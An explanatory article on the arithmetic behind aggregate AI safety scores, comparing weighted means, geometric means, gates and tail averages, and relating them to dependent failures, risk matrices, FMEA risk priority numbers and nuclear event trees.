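# Severity and Dependent Failures in Aggregate AI Safety Scores

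## How many safety checks become one score

An aggregate safety score is a single number or grade that summarizes how an AI system did on many tests. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, independent groups use them to rank models on public leaderboards, and regulators have begun to rely on the tests behind them. The score depends on both how the system behaved and the arithmetic used to combine the results, so two evaluators who agree on every result can still publish opposite rankings.

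The smallest unit is the check, a single test item or criterion that a system passes, fails or gets a grade on. A check might be a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, which the system passes by refusing. A benchmark is a set of checks that stays the same for every system and has a common scoring method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of which report simple pass rates. A second language model often does the grading, as explained in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, an international network that writes shared guidance for testers.

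In a red-team test, people or programs act as attackers and look for ways to make the system misbehave. A single check is harder to define in these tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

Anyone who builds an aggregate from such results makes four choices, sometimes without noticing. The first is the scale, which sets the values a single result can take. The second is the weights, which set how much each check counts. The third is the rule for combining results, such as taking the average or the worst result. The fourth is how to handle dependent failures, meaning failures that occur together more often than independent ones would. Even the scale can hide differences between results. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for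 AI Safety Evaluation* that the same "fail" can record a lack of ability, an over-cautious refusal or a broken tool.

### Two systems, twenty checks

A hypothetical test has 20 pass-fail checks. Fifteen cover minor harms, four cover serious ones and one covers a catastrophe. Severity means how bad the consequences of a failure are, regardless of how often it happens. The evaluator weights the checks by severity, giving each minor check a weight of 1, each serious check 10 and the catastrophic check 100. System A fails only the catastrophic check, while System B fails only four minor checks.

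Here qᵢ is the result on check i (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), wᵢ is its weight, W is the sum of the weights and n is the number of checks. In the tail average, the loss on a failed check is its weight. With 20 checks, the worst 5% is the single worst check.

| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Can other passes make up for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n | 95% | 80% | Yes, one for one |
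| Weighted mean | (w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ) / W | 35% | 97% | Yes, at the rate the weights fix |
| Geometric mean | q₁^(w₁/W) × … × qₙ^(wₙ/W) | 0 | 0 | Partly, but never for a zero |
| Minimum | smallest qᵢ | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gate on check g | pass only if q_g = 1 | fail | pass | Not for check g |
| Tail average | mean loss over the worst 5% | 100 | 1 | Only within the worst 5% |

The plain mean puts A 15 points ahead. The weighted mean is the passed checks' share of the total weight, which is 55 out of 155 for A and 151 out of 155 for B, so it puts B 62 points ahead.

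The evaluator has to choose the weight of 100, because the test data do not supply it. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD published in 2008 for people who build country rankings, treats weights as value judgements whatever method produces them. That applies to equal weights too. In a weighted mean, a weight of 100 commits the evaluator to treating one catastrophic failure as exactly as bad as 100 minor ones. An ordinal scale such as low, medium and high does not provide such ratios, though people often multiply ordinal scales together anyway.

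The mix of checks affects the score as much as the weights do. If the evaluator adds minor checks until there are 1,000, and A passes them all, A's weighted score rises from 35% to 91% even though A still has the catastrophic failure.

Weights can also change the score very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) used weights of 3 for life-safety questions about building rules, 2 for compliance questions and 1 for the rest. The weighting raised the error rate by about 4% on average, well within the noise. With 150 questions and a total weight of 386, it could have raised the rate by at most about 17%, because the average weight was already above 2. In the 20-check test, weighting could multiply the rate by almost 13. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a benchmark for secure programming, reports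 the severity-weighted score beside one with every weight set to 1. This takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how much the weights changed the result.

### Compensation and how to limit it

Every average allows compensation, meaning that a good result on one check can make up for a bad result on another. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a framework for judging software that reads invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) proves that changing the weights does not remove this problem. If a system gets a perfect result on every item except the critical one, where it scores 0, its weighted mean is 1 minus the critical item's share of the weight. It therefore ranks above a second system that scores slightly below that mean on every item, even though only the first system failed completely on the critical item.

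In the 20-check test, the catastrophic check holds 100/155 of the weight, which is already harsh. On a graded scale, A's 35% would still rank above a system that scored 30% on every check, including the catastrophic one, though neither system should be used. Lonkar concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have met the safety requirements, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them.

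Real scoring schemes can still give points to a system that causes harm. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), adds up scores for outcome safety, awareness of the threat and usefulness. Outcome safety gets the largest weight, but an agent that caused harm can still earn points for flagging the danger and completing the task.

The geometric mean multiplies results instead of adding them, so uneven results lower the score. The European Commission handbook compares a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that has 6 on all four. Both have an ordinary mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.14 and the second's is 6.

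When checks are pass-fail, a single failure makes the product 0, so A and B tie. Lonkar avoids this by replacing each q with (q + ε)/(1 + ε), where ε is a small offset. The scores then depend a good deal on ε. With the severity weights above, A gets 21% and B gets 94% when ε = 0.1, but A gets 1% and B gets 84% when ε = 0.001. The test results give no basis for choosing ε.

A geometric mean also lets a good value on one measure offset a poor value on another, in ways a reader may not expect. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that rates 18 models. It combines a model's safety score s with a measure c of its capability as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, and users set w with a slider. At w = 0.5, a capable and fairly safe model with s = 90 and c = 60 would score 60, and a weak and much less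 safe model with s = 40 and c = 10 would score the same. That may be defensible, since a weak model can do less damage, but the score no longer measures how safely the model behaves.

A worst-case score is the lowest result on any check, so high results elsewhere can't make up for it. With pass-fail checks, this score is too coarse to be much use. A and B both score 0 because each fails at least one check. The score also gets stricter as checks are added. A system that passes each check 90% of the time, independently, has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 checks and is nearly certain to fail at least once in 100.

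Emmerson and colleagues use a milder version. They put each test item to a model in several forms, some reworded and some embedded in a simulated workplace task. They then take the lowest result for each item and average those minima. All 18 models score 14 to 37 points lower than they do with a plain average. Three models with almost identical plain averages, about 72, drop to 36, 49 and 50. Because the final step is still an average, a model can make up for a terrible result on one item with good results on others.

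A gate is a rule that failing a named check fails the whole assessment, whatever the other results. The British driving test has one. Under the *Guide to assessment and marking* from the DVSA, the agency that runs the test, a candidate may collect up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure. Examiners ask whether the fault would fail the candidate if the rest of the drive had been perfect. A fails and B passes by that rule, which is surely the right result.

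Gates need a lot of evidence, so Lonkar sets the gate on an upper confidence bound for the error rate rather than on the observed rate. After n independent trials without an error, the exact 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and it takes about 2,995 clean trials to lower it to 1 in 1,000. System B passed the catastrophic check once, so n = 1 and the bound on its error rate is 95%. Although B got through the gate, an evaluator who treats that check as a sample of many similar situations has learned almost nothing about how often B would fail in them.

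### Expected loss and the worst few cases

Weighting failures by severity moves an aggregate score towards expected loss, which is the sum of each failure's probability times the loss it would cause. Yu and colleagues estimate this for copyright. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright items in HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. They multiply that rate by the share of queries that look like attacks (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. Replacing the average with a high but possible award of $2.9 million raises the expected loss above $1 million a year, although the pass rate is still 99.4%.

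Expected loss is still an average, so many small losses count the same as one huge loss when the totals match. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. If 50 of them do 1 unit of damage each and the rest do none, the mean loss is 0.05 units per answer. The mean is the same if a single answer does all 50 units of damage.

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of the largest losses, counting only a fixed share α of outcomes. When α is 1%, which is ten answers, the first scenario has ten losses of 1, so its tail average is 1. The second has one loss of 50 and nine zeros, so its tail average is 5.

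The comparison depends heavily on α. Both scenarios average 1 over the worst 5% (fifty answers), but over the worst 0.1% they average 1 and 50. So the evaluator should fix α before seeing the results. Good results outside the tail cannot improve a tail average, but zeros inside it still dilute a large loss, which is why the loss of 50 produced an average of only 5.

Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine aspects of reliability such as consistency into an overall score but leave safety out because violations are a tail risk. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. However, their separate safety figure is based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their expected severity. This is again an expected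 loss, which can be the same for frequent small harms and rare enormous ones.

### One fault, several failures

The calculations so far have treated each failure as a separate event. Suppose instead that B's four minor failures come from one fault, such as a filter that does not recognise requests in Welsh. B then loses 20 points on the plain mean for a single fault. Letting one underlying fault lower a score more than once is called double counting. If the evaluator merges the four checks into one, 17 checks remain and B passes 16 of them, about 94%.

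The two scores are comparable only if the merged list also applies to A, which then gets 16/17 too. The plain mean now gives a catastrophe the same score as a gap in a filter, so merging accounts for the dependence but not for severity.

A safety score should merge checks that fail because of the same fault only if the failures lead to a single harm. If four checks are Welsh wordings of the same request for a forbidden recipe, a user who gets the recipe once has it, and the other three failures add no harm. But if the four checks stand for the private records of four different customers, the same fault exposes four people. The score should then count four harms, even though an engineer planning repairs should count one fault.

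Driving examiners face the same problem. The DVSA forbids them to mark one error twice, but they may mark both poor control and poor observation in a manoeuvre such as reverse parking, because these are different errors even when they happen together. An examiner may also treat a minor fault as serious if the candidate keeps making it.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), by contrast, counts every repeated violation in full. It deducts 0.15 for each low-severity violation and 0.30 for each high-severity one until the score for that type of behaviour reaches 0. An agent stuck in a loop that commits the same low-severity violation seven times therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that commits four high-severity violations.

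An evaluator cannot decide which checks to merge from correlation alone. The European Commission handbook notes that two strongly correlated indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ may give one underlying quantity a weight of w₁ + w₂. Its example is two indicators of how firms use the internet, whether they are online and whether they have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Whether including both is double counting depends on what the index is meant to capture as well as on the correlation. Safety checks can likewise fail together and still cover different harms.

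Failures can be dependent in two basic ways. In a common-cause failure, several components or checks fail from one shared cause, like B's filter. In a cascading failure, one failure causes later ones. Lonkar gives the example of a program that reads a payroll payment of 480,000 on a bank statement as money coming in, not going out. Because the sign is wrong, the running balance no longer adds up, so a second check fails too.

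To tell a cascade from a common cause, an evaluator can correct the first failure by hand and rerun the remaining checks. The later checks should then pass in a cascade, but they will keep failing if the failures share a common cause, because the correction fixed only one symptom. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models' advice for industrial plants, reports both counts of the first failed check and the full distribution of failures. First-failure counts suit cascades but can mislead when failures share a common cause, since which check fails first may depend only on the order of the checks.

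### Fewer checks than there seem to be

Dependence also makes a score less precise than the number of checks suggests. If n checks have the same variance σ² and an average correlation r between pairs, the variance of their mean is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For independent checks it would be σ²/n. So n correlated checks carry the information of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 checks and r = 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. More checks of the same kind hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit from the other direction: as the effective number an evaluator wants approaches 1/r, the number of observations required goes to infinity.

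The factor 1 + (n − 1)r is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. In a benchmark, it usually applies to clusters of related questions, where n becomes the cluster size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule correlate at about 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, so the whole benchmark is about as informative as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

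Asking the same grader to rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item in one benchmark ten times and found that the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The problem is sometimes smaller than this, but the only way to know is to measure it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no loss of precision in a large collection of human votes on AI answers, in which prompts seldom repeat. But a small correlation can matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a general-knowledge benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and one pair of models had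 a design effect of 31.5.

Published safety results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic. In its model card, Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response from the card, though that rate is more relevant because users receive individual responses.

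A perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety when the checks are dependent. Suppose each of 20 checks has a 10% chance of failing. A system passes all 20 about 12% of the time if the checks are independent, but 90% of the time if they always pass or fail together. In the second case, passing all 20 is little more evidence of safety than passing one.

Severity weights also reduce the effective number of checks behind a score. For independent checks of equal variance, the effective number behind a weighted mean is (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²). If 15 of the 20 checks have weight 1, four have weight 10 and one has weight 100, the effective number is 155²/10,415, or about 2.3, because the check with weight 100 dominates the result. An evaluator who wants catastrophic failures to count heavily therefore needs many separate checks for them, not one check with a large weight.

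## Risk matrices and risk priority numbers

Engineers and governments combined severity with likelihood long before anyone scored AI systems. Their usual tool is the risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. An assessor places each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour, typically green, yellow or red, sets the hazard's priority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lets assessors define the bands with words such as "remote", rough descriptions such as "a single death", or numerical ranges. The most common size is 5 by 5, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, though some companies use 3 by 3 or 8 by 8.

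The colours in a risk matrix act as implicit weights on severity and likelihood. When designers give two cells the same colour, they treat them as equally urgent and so decide how much extra severity a lower likelihood can offset.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government publishes a matrix of 95 risks, which it explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each risk stands for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after officials set aside highly unlikely extremes. Officials score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The table gives the likelihood bands, along with the bands for deaths and economic cost from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

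| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | above 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each likelihood band starts about five times higher than the one before. On the impact scale, the starting point of each band rises tenfold for cost and about fivefold for deaths.

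A hazard with likelihood 2 and impact 4 has between 0.4 expected deaths (0.2% of 201, the low ends of the bands) and 10 (1% of 1,000, the high ends). A hazard with likelihood 3 and impact 3 also falls between 0.4 and 10. The matrix doesn't show which of the two is worse, and two hazards in the same cell can differ by a factor of 25. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression.

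Range compression is worst at the top of the scale, because the highest band has no upper limit. A pandemic that killed 200,000 people would get the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,001. The 2026 matrix puts a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill in the same cell as the loss of drinking water, with catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

The register's likelihood scores for malicious threats are not directly comparable with those for accidents and natural hazards. Officials assess malicious threats over two years and the others over five, because malicious threats change faster. A threat with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. If its rate stays constant, it has roughly a 10% chance over five years, and a natural hazard with the same yearly rate would score 4.

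### Which colourings are consistent

Cox defined risk as frequency times severity and asked how closely the colours in a risk matrix can match that definition. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the argument with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1.

The minimum requirement is weak consistency, which means that every hazard in a red cell must carry more risk than every hazard in a green one. A red cell and a green cell therefore can never share an edge. Hazards of equal risk lie on a curve along which frequency falls as severity rises, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. A curve of equal risk would cross a shared edge, so some hazards on the green side would carry more risk than some on the red side.

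Suppose the edge lies at a severity of 0.33, with a green cell to its left and a red cell to its right, both covering frequencies from 0.67 to 1. A hazard with severity 0.32 and frequency 0.95 has a risk of about 0.30 and is green, while one with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.70 is red even though its risk is lower, at about 0.25.

By a similar argument, no cell in the left column or the bottom row can be red, because each of those cells contains risks arbitrarily close to zero. A weakly consistent matrix with red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour.

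Cox adds two further requirements. Under betweenness, a small rise in frequency and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red. Under consistent colouring, equal risks should have equal colours. No grid can fully achieve that, so Cox enforces it only for red and green. Together, the three requirements leave just one way to colour a 3 by 3 matrix with three colours:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
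|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | green | yellow | red |
| Medium frequency | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low frequency | green | green | green |

A 4 by 4 matrix also has only one solution, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the four cells at the top right are red, and the rest are yellow.

A hazard of maximum severity with a frequency of 0.3 falls in the bottom right cell. Its risk is 0.3, but it gets the same green rating as a hazard with a risk of 0.0001. So a matrix can satisfy all of Cox's requirements and still give rare catastrophes the lowest priority, because frequency times severity is an expected loss.

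An organisation that is more afraid of catastrophes could colour the whole high-severity column red, which would work as a gate on severity. This would break Cox's rules, but it wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because the organisation would have a different view of what it most needs to avoid. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that a risk ranking always depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as on likelihood and outcome. On that view, the colours are meaningful only if the decision maker has chosen them.

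Even a consistent matrix can be used to rank only a few pairs of hazards reliably, because colour guarantees the right order only when one hazard is red and the other is green. If hazards are spread evenly over the 3 by 3 matrix, five-ninths are green and one-ninth are red, so a random pair contains one of each with probability 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. The same calculation gives 22% for the consistent 4 by 4 matrix. Cox found that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example fewer than 10%. The exact figure depends on the colouring and on where the hazards fall.

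### Worse than a coin toss

Besides having poor resolution, a risk matrix can misrank the hazards it does separate. Cox found that it can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be rarer.

A 2 by 2 matrix is enough to show why. Severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above and high if both are. Suppose that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity for every hazard.

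A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 has a risk of 0.135. Its severity and frequency are both below 0.5, so it gets a low rating. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 has a risk of only 0.065, but its frequency is above 0.5, so it gets a medium rating.

Every other pair of hazards with different ratings is also in the wrong order. The hazards rated low have severities between 0.25 and 0.5, and their risks range from 0.125 to about 0.141. The rest are rated medium, and their risks are at most 0.125. If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, the ratings differ for four-ninths of random pairs. Following the matrix and tossing a coin for ties would then identify the riskier hazard only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

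Few real sets of hazards lie on such a neat line, but Eight to Late points out that negative correlation is common. It seems likely for AI systems too, since small mistakes happen every day and catastrophes have so far been rare.

Inversions also happen without correlation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example, which uses an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the ratings differ only by severity, and the weekly leak is rated higher. But the hourly leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

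### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

Many organisations give each cell a score as well as a colour. Wall reports that they most often multiply the two band numbers. In the UK register, likelihood 2 and impact 4 would give 8, while likelihood 3 and impact 3 would give 9, even though both cells cover the same range of expected deaths, 0.4 to 10.

Multiplying the band numbers is a problem because they form an ordinal scale. Krisper relies on a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, in which an ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, where a value of 4 is twice as much as a value of 2. Multiplying the words "high" and "moderate" would make no sense, but replacing them with 3 and 2 makes the calculation look reasonable.

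Adding the band numbers works better in this case, since 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 both give 6. When every step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, adding the levels amounts to multiplying the quantities. The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 adds its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, which all have roughly logarithmic scales. Krisper objects that addition isn't defined for ordinal scales either. That is correct in general, but on logarithmic scales adding is valid if the steps are equal, which engineers can at least investigate.

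Adding the ratings still lets low ratings offset a high one. A hazard is in the standard's lowest class if its ratings total 6 or less. A hazard with the worst severity rating, 3, is in that class if its exposure is rated 1 and its controllability 2.

Wall gives another example, a US Army matrix with five levels of likelihood and four of consequence. Wall describes its scores as products, but the printed numbers are weighted sums, 0.4 times likelihood plus 0.6 times consequence. An almost certain event with marginal consequences scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, and an unlikely catastrophe scores the same, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Three steps of likelihood therefore offset two steps of severity, even though consequence has the larger weight.

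### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method in which engineers list the ways a product could fail. They traditionally rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 means the most severe, the most frequent or the hardest to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number, and work on the failures with the highest numbers first.

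Suppose a fault could kill the driver but is rare and easy to detect, with ratings of 10, 2 and 2. Its risk priority number is 40. A moderate fault rated 4, 4 and 4 gets 64, so the engineers would deal with the moderate fault first.

This ranking depends on the labels. Suppose the engineers relabel the levels, in the same order, with numbers that double each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512). The deadly fault then scores 512 × 2 × 2 = 2,048 and the moderate one scores 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so the ranking reverses even though both faults are still rated at the same levels. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either set of labels.

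The product also looks more precise than it is. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, and many of those products cover very different faults. For example, ratings of 10, 2 and 2 give a product of 40, and so do ratings of 2, 4 and 5.

Krisper also questions the detection rating, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. Detection doesn't change the severity, but catching a fault in the factory makes it less likely to reach a driver. The detection rating therefore concerns likelihood, so two of the three factors being multiplied concern likelihood and only one concerns severity.

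In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook. They replaced it with action priority, a table in which engineers look up severity first, then occurrence, then detection, to find a high, medium or low priority for action. Engineers no longer multiply the ratings, which removes the arithmetic problem.

Severity has more influence in the table than it had in the product, but rarity and easy detection can still compensate for it completely. The table gives low priority to both example faults, the deadly one rated 10, 2 and 2 and the moderate one rated 4, 4 and 4. The deadly fault no longer ranks below the moderate one, but it would get high priority only if its detection rating were 7 or more. A gate would require action on any fault with a severity of 10, and the handbook does not require this.

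### Many hazards at once

A matrix ranks hazards one at a time, and its colours can't be added up to give a total. In the consistent 3 by 3 matrix, a green hazard can have a risk as high as 0.33 and a red one a risk as low as 0.44. Two green hazards might therefore have a higher combined risk than a red one, or almost no risk. A reader can infer almost nothing about a system's total risk from a report that it has one red hazard and ten green ones.

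Averaging the scores can also understate severe harms. The 2025 register groups some of its most sensitive risks and plots each group at its members' average impact and likelihood scores. Suppose a group contains one attack that would kill 2,000 people and another that would kill four. On deaths alone, their impact scores are 5 and 1, which average 3, the band for 41–200 deaths. But the average number of deaths is 1,002, which belongs in band 5. Because the scale is logarithmic, averaging the scores is like taking the geometric mean of the deaths, which is about 89. A geometric mean has the opposite effect on harms from its effect on safety scores, because it lets a small harm pull down a very large one.

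A matrix also doesn't show whether failures are dependent. Suppose two hazards each have a 4% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.16%, which falls in the register's lowest band. If one always triggers the other, the chance of both is 4%, two bands higher. The hazards have the same positions on the matrix in either case.

The UK government warns in its 2026 guide that a national power outage could set off a "domino effect" across water, communications and transport, and it advises organisations to plan for simultaneous power and water failures. Yet its risk matrix plots power outages and water failure as separate risks. Officials can allow for a cascade by including the knock-on damage in the impact score of the outage that starts it, but anyone who then combined the two risks could count the damage from the water failure twice. This approach also does not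 account for a common cause, such as one storm that damages both networks.

Car engineers handle dependence outside the scoring table. As Krisper explains, ISO 26262 lets them split a demanding safety requirement between components that each meet a lower standard, but only if the components are independent enough to avoid common-cause failures. The engineers have to demonstrate that independence separately, because a component's rating doesn't show what it shares with the others. Nuclear engineers go further and draw fault trees, diagrams of how individual failures combine into an accident.

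A matrix of AI failures would have the same gap. If a model helped with malware and also leaked passwords, the two failures would occupy the same two cells whether they came from separate weaknesses or a single one.

### The case for matrices

People who use risk matrices mostly defend them as an aid to discussion, which can be worth more than the rating itself. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead inexperienced or biased users. But Talbot argues that they produce timely results in workshops, bring some consistency to priorities and focus decision makers on the biggest risks.

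A risk matrix is reasonable as a screening tool if it is weakly consistent, because every hazard in red then carries more risk than every hazard in green, and a team with little time can start with the red ones. It is harder to defend when an organisation uses the cells to divide a budget or approve a product, because those decisions depend on differences in risk within a colour and on whether the green hazards are negligible or merely rare.

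*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well matrices communicate risk in two randomised experiments with UK adults, using the likelihood bands of the national register. In the first, 1,426 people saw two flood risks either on a matrix or in a short text and answered 18 questions comparing them. People who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers, compared with 7.21 for those who read the text, a difference that could be due to chance.

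In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the researchers changed the labels on the scales. Half the participants saw levels labelled 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show the fivefold steps. The average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39. The new labels also helped people who saw only text, so much of the benefit came from the numbers rather than the grid. Matrices had a modest advantage over text when the researchers included simpler questions. Participants saw only one or two risks at a time, though, and a matrix may be more useful with 95 risks.

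These results support an easy change, labeling bands with numbers that reflect the size of the steps between them. AI evaluators can do the same when they sort jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, into severity bands. This makes the scale clearer, but it can't restore the information lost by sorting into bands.

Krisper would abandon matrices altogether and instead estimate a range for each quantity, simulate many possible outcomes and plot the chance of losing more than any given amount. This plot keeps rare, enormous losses visible, but there may be very little data for estimating the ranges for new kinds of AI failure.

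### A framework for warnings

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a more ambitious repair, from weather forecasting. It starts with a flaw in matrices that treat moderate, severe and extreme outcomes as separate categories. Suppose a matrix triggers a warning only when at least one category has a probability of 10% or more. A forecast of 9% for each of the three categories triggers nothing, while a forecast of 11% for moderate and zero for the others triggers a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast gives a 27% chance of at least moderate harm, including a 9% chance of extreme harm.

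Taggart and Wilke nest the categories, so that "moderate or worse" includes "severe or worse", which includes "extreme". The forecaster gives a probability for each category, which selects one cell in each column of the matrix. They use a worst-case rule, so the warning is the highest level among those cells.

The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed event does harm c_m and a false alarm does harm c_f, the forecaster should warn once the probability of the event reaches c_f / (c_f + c_m). Suppose residents of a hypothetical flood-prone town consider a missed moderate flood as bad as a false alarm, a missed severe flood three times as bad, and a missed extreme flood four times as bad. The thresholds are then 50% for a moderate flood, 25% for a severe one, and 20% for an extreme one. This gives the bands a stated purpose and lets the town openly debate how bad each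 mistake is.

The framework also gives forecasters a penalty score, where lower is better. For each threshold p, the penalty is p for a false alarm and 1 − p for a miss, multiplied by a weight. The town's weights are 1 for a yellow warning, 3 for orange and 10 for red. A forecaster who gives no warning of a moderate flood gets a penalty of 0.5. One who gives no warning of an extreme flood fails at all three levels and gets a penalty of 0.5 + 2.25 + 8 = 10.75. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the bands that match their real beliefs, so they have no incentive to exaggerate or play down a risk.

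The framework can also account for some dependence between hazards. A category may cover several hazards, such as large hail and damaging wind. If these two each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19% when they are independent and 10% when they always occur together. The forecaster has to know which case is closer to the truth, but can then use the combined probability in the matrix.

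Taggart and Wilke compare forecasters by their mean score over many cases, which again lets good forecasts compensate for bad ones. The town's weights penalize a missed extreme flood heavily, but a forecaster who misses one can still make up for it by avoiding 22 false yellow alarms that a rival issues.

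## Common-cause failures in nuclear reactor risk analysis

A risk matrix rates hazards one at a time, but a serious reactor accident usually takes several failures together. Nuclear engineers account for such combinations with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the accidents a plant could have, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and add up the results. The pioneering example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. Some researchers now want to use the same method in AI safety benchmarks.

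### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree follows one initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, through the safety systems that should contain it. The tree splits wherever a system can work or fail, and each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Suppose a pipe bursts once every 1,000 years on average, emergency cooling fails in 1% of those cases, and the containment building then fails to hold in the radioactivity 10% of the time. The tree then has three sequences, to which we can assign equally hypothetical costs.

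| After the pipe bursts | Frequency per year | Cost | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.00099 | $10 million | $9,900 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.000009 | $5 billion | $45,000 |
| Cooling and containment both fail | 0.000001 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The frequencies add up to 0.001, the frequency of burst pipes, because every accident that starts with a burst pipe follows exactly one path. An analyst can therefore add up the expected costs without counting any accident twice. A checklist that deducted points separately for failures of the pipe, the cooling and the containment would penalise the worst accident three times.

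An event tree assigns consequences to a whole sequence of failures, not to each failure separately. A leaky containment building does no harm while the cooling works, but it makes a core melt far worse. A fixed severity weight for each check can't capture this dependence.

Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident sequences and put the total chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They then calculated the consequences of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. They estimated the yearly chance of an accident that killed 10 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 3 million per reactor, and of one that killed 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million. Krisper would use estimates like these instead of a risk matrix.

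The probabilities at each branch come from fault trees. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the causes, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. It also records whether any one cause is enough or several must occur together.

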